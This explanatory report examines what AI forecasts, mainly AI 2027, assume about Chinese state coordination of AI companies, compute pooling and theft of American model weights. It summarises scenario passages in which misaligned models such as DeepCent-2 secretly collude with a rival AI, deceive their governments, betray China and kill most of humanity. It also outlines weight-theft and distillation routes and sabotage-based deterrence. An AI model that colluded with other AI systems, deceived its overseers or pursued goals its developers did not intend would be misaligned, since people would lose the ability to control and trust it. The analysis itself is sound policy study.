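# Assumptions about Chinese state-led AI development in forecasts and scenarios

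## What a forecast has to assume about Chinese AI

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually cover China, because Chinese companies build most of the strongest models outside the United States. Forecasters have to assume how many separate AI projects China has, how closely the Chinese state coordinates them, and who can access the best models, especially American ones. These assumptions can vary independently. The state could merge its companies and still have no access to American models, or it could leave a dozen companies competing while its spies steal American models. Forecasters often make all three assumptions at once, without saying so, when they write about what "China" has or will do.

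### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model, and the resulting numbers are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. RAND, an American research organisation, defines a frontier model in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. The choice of definition affects how many Chinese projects count as frontier, because a model six months behind the American leaders fails RAND's definition but may well meet the looser one.

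Compute is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from using more compute during inference. A chip shortage therefore hampers a developer both in training models and in running them for users.

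Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter label that also requires releasing things like code and training data, though people disagree about how much. A developer cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than if the model ran only on the company's servers.

### Forecasts, scenarios and tabletop exercises

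A forecast gives a date or a probability for a claim that can later be checked, such as a 20% chance that the Chinese state merges two named AI companies before 2028. A scenario is a story of how events might unfold. It shows how one assumption leads to the next, but a scenario with many steps rarely comes true in full. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

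A scenario forecast tells a dated story and tries to make its claims specific enough to check. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time, discarded the first complete version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year 2027 was their single most likely year for AI with general human-level ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario's leading Chinese company, "DeepCent", is fictional. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that they did not want to single out one of the real companies with strong projects, such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

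Other scenario writers do not claim to predict. Bengio and colleagues publish four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, in the same volume as forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges its scenarios along two axes, the speed of progress and how few actors control advanced development. The second axis is close to the question of how many projects exist.

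In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and make decisions turn by turn, while a facilitator decides the consequences. These exercises are good at revealing moves that nobody had thought of, but they are weak evidence of how likely a move is. If the players representing China keep pooling its AI chips, that may only reflect what they already believed about China.

### The Chinese developers

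WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings by a data company, picks out five independent developers that have pulled ahead since 2023: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. It sets them against five incumbents with frontier models of their own, namely Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On that count China has ten projects. The ones that come up most often are these:

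- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In February 2026 it was the most followed organisation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and releases many of them openly.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models and runs a cloud business, Volcano Engine.
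- Tencent, which operates the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and makes the GLM models. It trained one of them, GLM-Image, on Chinese chips, as IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) notes.
- Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin leads in Beijing, dates from 2023 and makes the Kimi models.
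- MiniMax, a Shanghai company from 2021, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, one day after Zhipu.
- Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to those of the American company Nvidia, and sells the cloud services and programming tools that go with them.

The ten are not strangers to each other. WireScreen found that Tencent has put money into all five independents while competing with them.

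### The levels of the party-state

"The state" loosely refers to the Communist Party and the many government bodies under it. The central leadership sets priorities, partly through Party commissions. Sheehan describes the agencies below it in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The Ministry of Science and Technology became the office of the Party's Central Commission on Science and Technology after a reorganisation in 2023, and now concentrates on strategy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy and has much influence over compute and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes the AI regulations, and the industry ministry co-signs them. Sheehan adds that one coordinating role in this system was never made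 public and that its effectiveness is unclear.

The division of labour between agencies has shifted before. Under the national AI plan of 2017, the science ministry took the lead and the Cyberspace Administration played only a marginal part, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025).

Provinces and cities have their own AI policies. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from an American foreign-policy institute, describes compute vouchers, which subsidise a company's use of processing power, along with model subsidies and schemes to attract talent. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments bring AI firms into line with central goals mostly by paying them rather than giving them orders, and that legal and institutional limits restrict the sharing of government data with companies. State funds also invest in AI companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's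 AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts recent state commitments to AI ventures at hundreds of billions of yuan, and WireScreen traced shareholdings to state bodies ranging from the national pension fund to a district office.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the roles of government and companies with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Provinces and cities also compete for talent and high-tech investment. Anyone who forecasts that China will move its chips and researchers to a single site must therefore assume that the central leadership would override the cities that lose them.

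### Five degrees of state coordination

State coordination covers any state action that steers what AI companies build. It comes in five degrees.

1. Guidance. Officials publish goals or let companies know what they would prefer. Yu gives the example of informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia products.
2. Funding. The state supplies grants, cheap credit, vouchers or investment, and the company still decides what to build.
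3. Allocation of chips. Officials decide which developer gets how much compute. A voucher does not count, because the company that receives it chooses the work. An order to send new chips to a named laboratory does.
4. Compulsory sharing between companies. Developers must hand one another their methods, data or compute, but remain separate firms.
5. Merger or ownership. The state combines research teams into one project, or takes ownership or direct command of the companies.

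Some measures fall between the degrees. A procurement mandate, which obliges a buyer to use Chinese chips, is stronger than guidance but does not set how many chips each developer gets. Such mandates may become more common, since RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* describes a shift away from direct spending as local budgets tightened after about 2021.

The fifth degree combines centralisation and nationalisation, which can happen separately. Centralisation moves researchers, chips or data into one project, while nationalisation puts companies under state ownership or command. China's three big telephone operators are all state-owned and still compete for customers, so a nationalised AI industry could still have several projects. A small state shareholding counts as funding, not nationalisation, unless it brings control.

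A forecast also has to assume what the coordination is meant to achieve. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing toward other goals, because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. If that is right, extensive coordination could help put AI in factories but do little to improve China's leading model.

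### Why the assumptions change a forecast

In a hypothetical example, a country has 120 units of compute and the leading American company has 100, where a unit is a fixed number of chips. Training a new frontier model takes 3,600 unit-days, so the American company needs 36 days if it uses all its chips.

| How the country divides its 120 units | Units in its leading project | Days to train the model |
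|---|---|---|
| Six equal companies | 20 | 180 |
| One company with half, five sharing the rest | 60 | 60 |
| One pooled project | 120 | 30 |

The national total is the same in every row, but the leading project ranges from five times slower than its American rival to slightly faster. Guidance and funding can enlarge the total, while allocation, compute sharing and mergers can move a country from one row to another without any new chips. In *AI 2027*, the fictional pooled site holds 10% of the world's AI compute, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with a single top American laboratory.

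In practice, pooling would gain less than the table suggests. Companies need chips to serve paying customers, and combining chips of different makes in different cities wastes some of their capacity. A merger also takes time, and it would stop six laboratories from pursuing six separate research ideas.

If the country had a copy of the American model's weights, it could skip the training run whichever row it was in. Its compute would still limit how many copies of the model it could run, and the pooled project could run six times as many as any one of the six equal companies.

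### Ways to obtain a model's abilities

Stealing the weights is the most direct route. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief would still need compute for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. The size of the weights gives some protection, because a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed. RAND lists 38 ways to attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery.

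Research know-how can also be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods and design ideas aren't stored in a single file and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. They reduce the work the thief has to put into research, but the thief still has to train a model.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. It works only on models that outsiders can query, so a company that keeps its best model in-house is safe from it for the time being. RAND counts distillation among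 its 38 attacks, and readers comparing claims about "theft" have to check whether each claim includes it.

Developers can build on open-weight models from another country without an attack. An American start-up can use Kimi as freely as a Chinese one can use an American open-weight model. The drawback is that open models lag behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

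Finally, a government may gain access to its own companies' models by request, by contract or by force. RAND mostly assumes in its analysis that the thief is foreign, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. The Chinese state could therefore use the best Chinese model without any merger. Rival Chinese companies would not benefit unless the state passed the weights on to them.

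### RAND's security levels

The likelihood of theft depends on the defender as well as the attacker. RAND grades defences by the strongest attacker they can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, at moderate effort or without a particular target |
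| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives an operation. The leading institutions can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, while an SL5-type operation is one of a handful that a top state treats as its highest priorities. A forecaster who expects China to make one American model its main intelligence target is assuming an SL5-type operation.

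RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5), and that it would probably take help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a later effort to write a standard for SL5. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the two lowest levels but split over the top two. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the attack a priority.

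## China in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the most detailed published account of a state-led Chinese AI effort. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it in April 2025 with long footnotes and several research supplements. In the story, China starts pooling its chips and researchers in mid-2026 and steals the best American model in February 2027. The first date has passed, and the second is about two months away. The story's leading American and Chinese companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are fictional, as are the events involving them.

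### How the team worked

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it as a readable story. People who gave feedback included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. AI 2027 gives the number of tabletop exercises as about 25, while the AI Futures Project's staff page gives it as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants.

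Writing the scenario one period at a time, each starting from the one before, is good for checking whether its events are consistent. To have China build a giant data centre, for example, the team had to decide where the chips come from, how much electricity they need and who goes without them. The method can't show how likely the events are. If China's leaders never merge the companies, most of the later events in China would no longer follow, and AI 2027 gives a date for that decision but no probability.

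Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because for those years they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they think AI could plausibly advance up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. The merger of Chinese AI companies begins in the better-grounded period, but it is a political decision and can't be predicted by extending a trend in chip production.

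Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, wrote the two supplements most relevant to China. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) labels its estimates of how many chips exist and who uses them "uncertain but informed", and calls its breakdown of how the leading company uses its chips a best guess. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) relies partly on anonymous polls at two security workshops, one with 27 respondents and one with about ten.

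### From separate companies to one project

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The team measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. China has 3 million units, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and a footnote in *AI 2027* accounts for the increase:

- Two million Huawei Ascend 910C chips add 800,000 units.
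- About 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s add 450,000.
- Roughly a million weaker foreign chips, which China can import legally, add the last 250,000.

In AI 2027, Chinese chips supply a little over half of China's new compute, although they are about three years behind the best chips from Taiwan. Smuggled chips supply another 30%. Ending smuggling completely would slow China, but it would still have most of its new compute.

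In AI 2027, DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. A footnote bases this gap partly on DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 before o1 launched. That is a reasonable guess, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a six-month gap.

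Until now the General Secretary, China's top leader, has favoured manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Hawks in the Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race, and he commits to nationalising AI research. The companies must start sharing information immediately, but at first they exchange only ideas because they are busy finishing existing work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and splitting tasks between data centres. One site might train a new model while another supplies artificial training data and a third runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

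The state also creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and guarded offices and housing where the researchers will eventually move. The site soon has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster of AI chips, but it is at least a year from having the chips to use it.

In AI 2027, the collective already uses almost 50% of China's AI compute in mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ. Companies need much of the remaining compute for existing services, especially recommendation algorithms for the internet and social networks, and many chips sit in small clusters too far apart to be useful. The CDZ doesn't get all the new chips because some companies had already placed large orders for other purposes and don't want to give everything to the national project. The state gradually overcomes their resistance,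 and the CDZ's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of the year.

AI 2027 calls all this nationalisation. In the scenario, the state takes command of research and chips, but AI 2027 describes no change in who owns the companies. It mostly describes centralisation, which DeepCent's competitors could in principle undergo while formally remaining private firms.

The team documents the chips in detail and gives some evidence for the lag, but it offers much less for the General Secretary's change of mind, which triggers the other steps. In the security supplement, Dean repeats the mid-2026 date without arguing for it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's supply of domestic chips as fragmented across developers and with high defect rates, both of which make large training runs harder. A merger would help with the fragmentation, but that doesn't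 show whether Chinese leaders would choose one.

### The theft of Agent-2

Chinese spies have been taking research secrets from OpenBrain all along. Stealing a model's weights is a bigger operation, and the Chinese leadership thinks it may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's 2026 model, would help China immediately but might prevent it from stealing a better model later. But if China waits, OpenBrain's defences may become too strong.

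In AI 2027, China waits to steal OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 but decides not to release it. Only about 200 employees, 50 American officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company know what the model can do. China cannot distill Agent-2 while it is kept secret, so it needs the weights to get the model.

In February 2027 OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the American government. China's leaders see how important the model is and order their spies and hackers to steal it, and they succeed. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do no serious immediate damage, because the CDZ has cut its outside connections and now holds 40% of China's AI compute.

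Dean expects a theft partly because he puts OpenBrain's protection of its weights at level 3 on RAND's scale in early 2027, and RAND does not expect that level to stop the leading state-backed groups. He also cites a poll at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, in which 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. The question covered any state and five years, so the poll is much stronger evidence for a theft than for one by China in February 2027.

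In the supplement, Dean also estimates how many insiders China could use. He starts from the number of spies in the Manhattan Project and assumes that about 0.5% of the OpenBrain employees with access to its most important recent research leak to China. He raises this to 1% for 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000, some of whom would be acting under coercion. One wartime project is a weak basis for such a rate, but the theft needs only a few insiders.

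China does not steal a second model. After the theft, OpenBrain restricts large transfers out of its data centres, and stealing the next model, Agent-3, would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect a larger operation in advance. Until August 2027, China keeps one source inside OpenBrain, who passes on research secrets but no model weights.

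DeepCent has the stolen weights of Agent-2 but only about half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread over a larger number of weaker chips of different makes, which are harder to connect and program. AI 2027 treats most of these difficulties as a matter of effort and testing, and DeepCent puts Agent-2 to work on them. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does. The scenario's close race in the spring of 2027 partly depends on this optimistic assumption about how quickly a stolen model could improve the systems it runs on.

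### How much compute the project has

In the story, "almost 50%" is the share of Chinese compute working for the collective at any site, while the later percentages cover only the CDZ. Multiplying each percentage by China's share of world compute gives the project's share of world compute. A chart in *AI 2027* shows the CDZ's share of Chinese compute rising from zero at the end of 2025 to 70% in December 2027.

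| Date in the story | China's share of world compute | Part of Chinese compute | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% | 50%, the collective | 6% |
| February 2027 | 12% | 40%, the CDZ | 4.8% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 60%, the CDZ | 6% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 75%, all of DeepCent | 7.5% |
| December 2027 | 12% | 70%, the CDZ | 8.4% |

The story gives no world share for China in February or December 2027, so those rows use the mid-2026 figure of 12%. Using the story's August figure of 10% instead would put the CDZ at 7% at the end of the year.

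The 40% figure for February comes from a calculation in a footnote. China's compute has doubled since early 2026, so half of it is new, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. However, the state only began sending 80% of new chips to the CDZ in mid-2026. China had 3 million units then and has 5 million in February, and 80% of the 2 million added in between is 1.6 million, or 32% of the total. China would also have to move some older chips to the site to reach 40%, though the difference doesn't affect the plot.

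The mismatch with the summary is larger. The AI Futures Project states there, under 2026, that the CDZ holds 10% of the world's AI compute, but according to a footnote in the scenario, the site still has only 2 million units in February 2027. Dean estimates the world total at 40 million at the end of 2026, so the CDZ would have about 5%. To reach 10%, it would need 83% of China's chips if China has 12% of world compute, or all of them if China has 10%.

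The compute supplement has a figure for the whole national effort but none for the CDZ alone. Dean projects that China's share of world compute will stay at around 13% until the end of 2027, and that by then 90% of it will go into developing advanced general AI, which gives the national effort about 12% of world compute. The summary's 10% lies between this and the 8.4% calculated above for the CDZ, but both of those figures are for December 2027, not 2026. The main story compares OpenBrain's 20% in August 2027 with "DeepCent's 10%", which is China's entire share, even though a footnote gives DeepCent only 75% of Chinese compute. The summary may similarly treat the site, the company and the country as one.

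The drop from about 13% to 10% for China as a whole may have a similar cause. For 2024, Dean adds the chips that China's four largest internet companies own to half of those in the "rest of the world", since many of the latter are in Malaysia and Singapore and probably serve Chinese users. The same sum with his 2027 ownership figures gives 8% plus 2.5%, or 10.5%. Chips smuggled to other Chinese buyers could make up the difference. This is a guess, since he does not explain it.

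The supplement also shows what pooling is worth. At the end of 2024, by Dean's estimate, China used 14% of the world's AI compute and put a fifth of that into developing general AI, which comes to about 3% of the world total. Three years later China's overall share is slightly smaller, but the part going into general AI is four times as large. All of that gain comes from taking chips away from other uses. Without it, China's developers would have 2.6% of world compute to divide among themselves at the end of 2027, against 20% for the leading American company. (In another passage the supplement gives the starting point as 40% of Chinese compute and 2% of the world's, which can't both be right.)

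*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion of a large Huawei computing system, says that *AI 2027*'s compute supplement "basically completely ignores China" in its section on production. The criticism fits that section, which extrapolates mainly from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, but it fits the scenario as a whole less well, since Huawei's chips make up more than half of China's new compute in the story. Measurements so far suggest that the scenario's estimates of China's compute are too high. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, not counting foreign chips they rented.

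### What the stolen weights add

OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, and *AI 2027* expresses the effect as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 with Agent-1 in early 2026, 2 with the latest version of Agent-1 a year later, and 3 with Agent-2.

Dean puts DeepCent's algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the normal pace in December 2026. If Agent-2 raises that to 3 times, DeepCent makes six months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, instead of three months' worth. Overall progress speeds up less, because only about half of it comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from adding compute, which the models do not speed up. The average of the two halves rises from 1.25 times the normal pace to 2 times, a gain of 60%.

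Stealing Agent-1 would have helped China less than stealing Agent-2. According to the story, Agent-1 could have sped up China's research by nearly 50% in early 2026. But in the supplement, DeepCent's own models already speed up its research by 15% by then, so the gain from Agent-1 would have been about 30%. On these numbers, the Chinese leadership benefited from waiting for Agent-2.

The security supplement follows both companies through 2027, assuming that OpenBrain does not slow down:

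| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's as a percentage of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

In April, two months after the theft, DeepCent is almost level with OpenBrain. By August it has fallen well behind, because OpenBrain has since trained better models and has twice the compute to run them and their experiments. American sabotage widens the gap at the end of the year. Dean assumes that it cuts DeepCent's multiplier by 40% in December, to 200. Without the sabotage, the multiplier would be about 333, still only a third of OpenBrain's.

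Even so, the theft greatly affects the timing. DeepCent goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027. Had it stayed six months behind, it would have built its own equivalent of Agent-2 around July 2027, with a multiplier of 3, when OpenBrain was approaching 25. With the stolen weights, it has a multiplier of 10 in August. Some of that improvement is due to the remaining spy, who told China how Agent-3 worked and what OpenBrain planned for Agent-4.

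### DeepCent in the two endings

The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4, their newest model, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. Those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. By November DeepCent is three months behind and China wants a pause. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the models themselves may be dangerous. He offers large concessions, but the American President refuses. In 2028 the Chinese model DeepCent-2, also misaligned, secretly makes a deal with its American counterpart, and each encourages its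 own country's arms build-up. The two governments sign a peace deal in 2029 and replace both systems with a joint successor, which in fact serves the goals of the old ones and kills almost all of humanity in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model that its researchers can monitor, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. The President responds much as the General Secretary did in 2026. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

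DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without losing ground. The Party orders it to adopt a quick fix, which fails. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American model in return for resources in space. Around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

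China's government loses control of its AI in both endings, even though for most of 2027 it has more authority over the project than the US government has over OpenBrain. AI 2027 attributes the loss to technical failure under time pressure. DeepCent has even less expertise than OpenBrain in making advanced AI pursue the intended goals, and merging China's AI companies does not change that.

### Which links the plot needs

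The plot depends on DeepCent being so close behind OpenBrain in October 2027 that a pause seems likely to give China the lead. DeepCent is two months behind in both endings, and the committee votes to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so the gap makes the vote close but doesn't decide it. If DeepCent were a year behind, the members who wanted to continue would lose their best argument. Much of the pressure to continue would remain, however, if American officials still believed that China was close.

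Without the theft, there would have to be another reason for DeepCent to be so close to OpenBrain. Pooling compute would not be enough, because even the merged project has only half as much as OpenBrain. Other American companies would still put some pressure on OpenBrain, since in July 2027 they release models close to what it had in January. They could make OpenBrain hurry, but they would give the government no national security reason to let it hurry. The theft also brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain, although the AI Futures Project writes in its summary that the government wanted more control of the company anyway.

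Pooling matters mainly because it lets DeepCent exploit the stolen Agent-2 weights. If Chinese developers still shared 2.6% of world compute in 2027, whichever of them received Agent-2 could run far fewer copies and experiments, and OpenBrain would extend its lead sooner. The later chapters depend on pooling more than the theft scene does. Spies could steal the weights even if China had a dozen separate labs, and Washington might be just as alarmed for a few months.

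In the story, the CDZ also protects the Chinese project from sabotage. Dean expects the concentrated site to help China secure its models against top-level state attacks a few months before the United States does. If the American cyberattacks of early 2027 had crippled DeepCent, the pressure on the committee would have eased. But concentration also gives attackers a single target, and in *AI 2027* DeepCent works more cautiously for that reason. The plot might work equally well with several well-guarded sites.

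Many of the remaining details could change without affecting the outcome. The data centre could be somewhere other than Tianwan, and the state would not have to own anything, provided that one developer gets most of the chips. The merger could probably start some months later than mid-2026, as long as DeepCent has enough compute by the time it obtains Agent-2. China's share of world compute could be 10% or 13%. At 5%, however, the pooled project would have about a quarter of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027 instead of half, even if it took every chip in the country, and the stolen weights would have to make up for a much larger gap in compute.

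## How other scenarios picture Chinese AI

At the turning point of *AI 2027*, China has a merged project, a stolen American model and a gap of two months. Six other works have shaped how people think about Chinese AI, and only some of them try to predict what will happen:

- *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought AI with general human-level ability was plausible by 2027 and urged the US government to treat it as a matter of national security.
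- *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They propose a way for states to deter each other from racing to AI far beyond human ability.
- CFG's *The future of AI* contains the five scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which take account of events up to April 2025. CFG wrote them for policymakers and decided against giving probabilities.
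- Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures in order to argue for stricter American policy towards China.
- ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, tells three fictional stories about a Chinese model with dangerous hacking abilities.
- *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from July 2026, is by the team behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

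### One rival or many companies

Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about "the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) as a single competitor. He argued that it had not yet recognised the importance of AI, but would mobilise huge resources once it did. He said little about whether or how China's AI companies would work together. He also expected the US government to take charge of American frontier research by 2027 or 2028, which would make the race one between governments.

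Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also treat each state as a single actor, and their argument relies more heavily on that assumption. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival lasting dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If both governments know this, neither should attempt such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

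China could deter the United States without merging any companies, since its intelligence services can attack American data centres however its AI industry is organised. Deterring China is harder if it has ten frontier developers. American agencies would have to watch all ten, and Beijing would have to know what each was training to stop a project before the Americans did.

CFG makes the number of projects an explicit variable, but only worldwide, so a race between one merged American project and one merged Chinese project would still count as decentralised. CFG says that its dimensions are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

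CFG's "Arms race" depicts China most like *AI 2027* does. In the story, the American president starts a secret project with the three leading US labs in the second half of 2026. When China finds out, its president orders Chinese companies to form a consortium with the government. The companies pool their compute, stop publishing model weights and plan to move researchers to a new AI zone near the Three Gorges Dam. The government also tells SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, to prioritize AI chips over phone chips.

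In *AI 2027*, China merges its labs because it is falling behind, whereas in CFG's story it does so in response to an American merger. Someone who finds CFG's version more convincing has less reason to expect a Chinese merger as long as the US government leaves American labs separate.

Both stories also include a special zone beside a large power station and spies who wait for a better model before acting. These similarities are not independent support for *AI 2027*, because CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland and generally used the compute projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own.

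In CFG's "Take-off" scenario, both governments avoid "cumbersome state-run projects" and support national champions instead. The Chinese president arranges an alliance between UnboundAI, a fictional developer of open models, and a technology company with plenty of chips. UnboundAI gets five times as much compute, and its competitors stay in business. In "Big AI", Beijing invests heavily in AI and chips but doesn't pick a champion, and Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027.

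CFG developed its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One question is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Investing more than $10 billion counts, and so does nationalising domestic companies. A subsidy programme and a forced merger can therefore lead to the same answer, although a merger would enlarge China's leading project far more.

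Unless there is an international agreement, CFG also ruled out a clear Chinese lead, which a forecaster might want to consider. Its rule bars scenarios that combine a developer a year ahead of everyone else with an American lead over China of less than a year. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer a year ahead would meet both conditions.

Anthropic refers to Chinese labs in the plural but describes them as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". Chinese companies are clearly subject to Chinese law, but "control" is vaguer. It could mean that officials censor a chatbot's answers, or that they decide which models a lab trains. Anthropic gives one specific consequence, arguing that the Party would have had first access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview if a Chinese lab had been the first to build one.

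### What Beijing would do with a dangerous model

ChinaTalk wrote three stories about what Beijing would do if a Chinese company developed a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own and combine them into an attack. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Chinese model in the stories is GLM 6, an imagined model from the real company Zhipu (Z.ai).

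In the open release, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security researchers discover what it can do a few days later, too late for anyone to recall it. Beijing accepts the damage because companies around the world are adopting the model, but it introduces stricter licensing that requires later models to be tested for hacking abilities.

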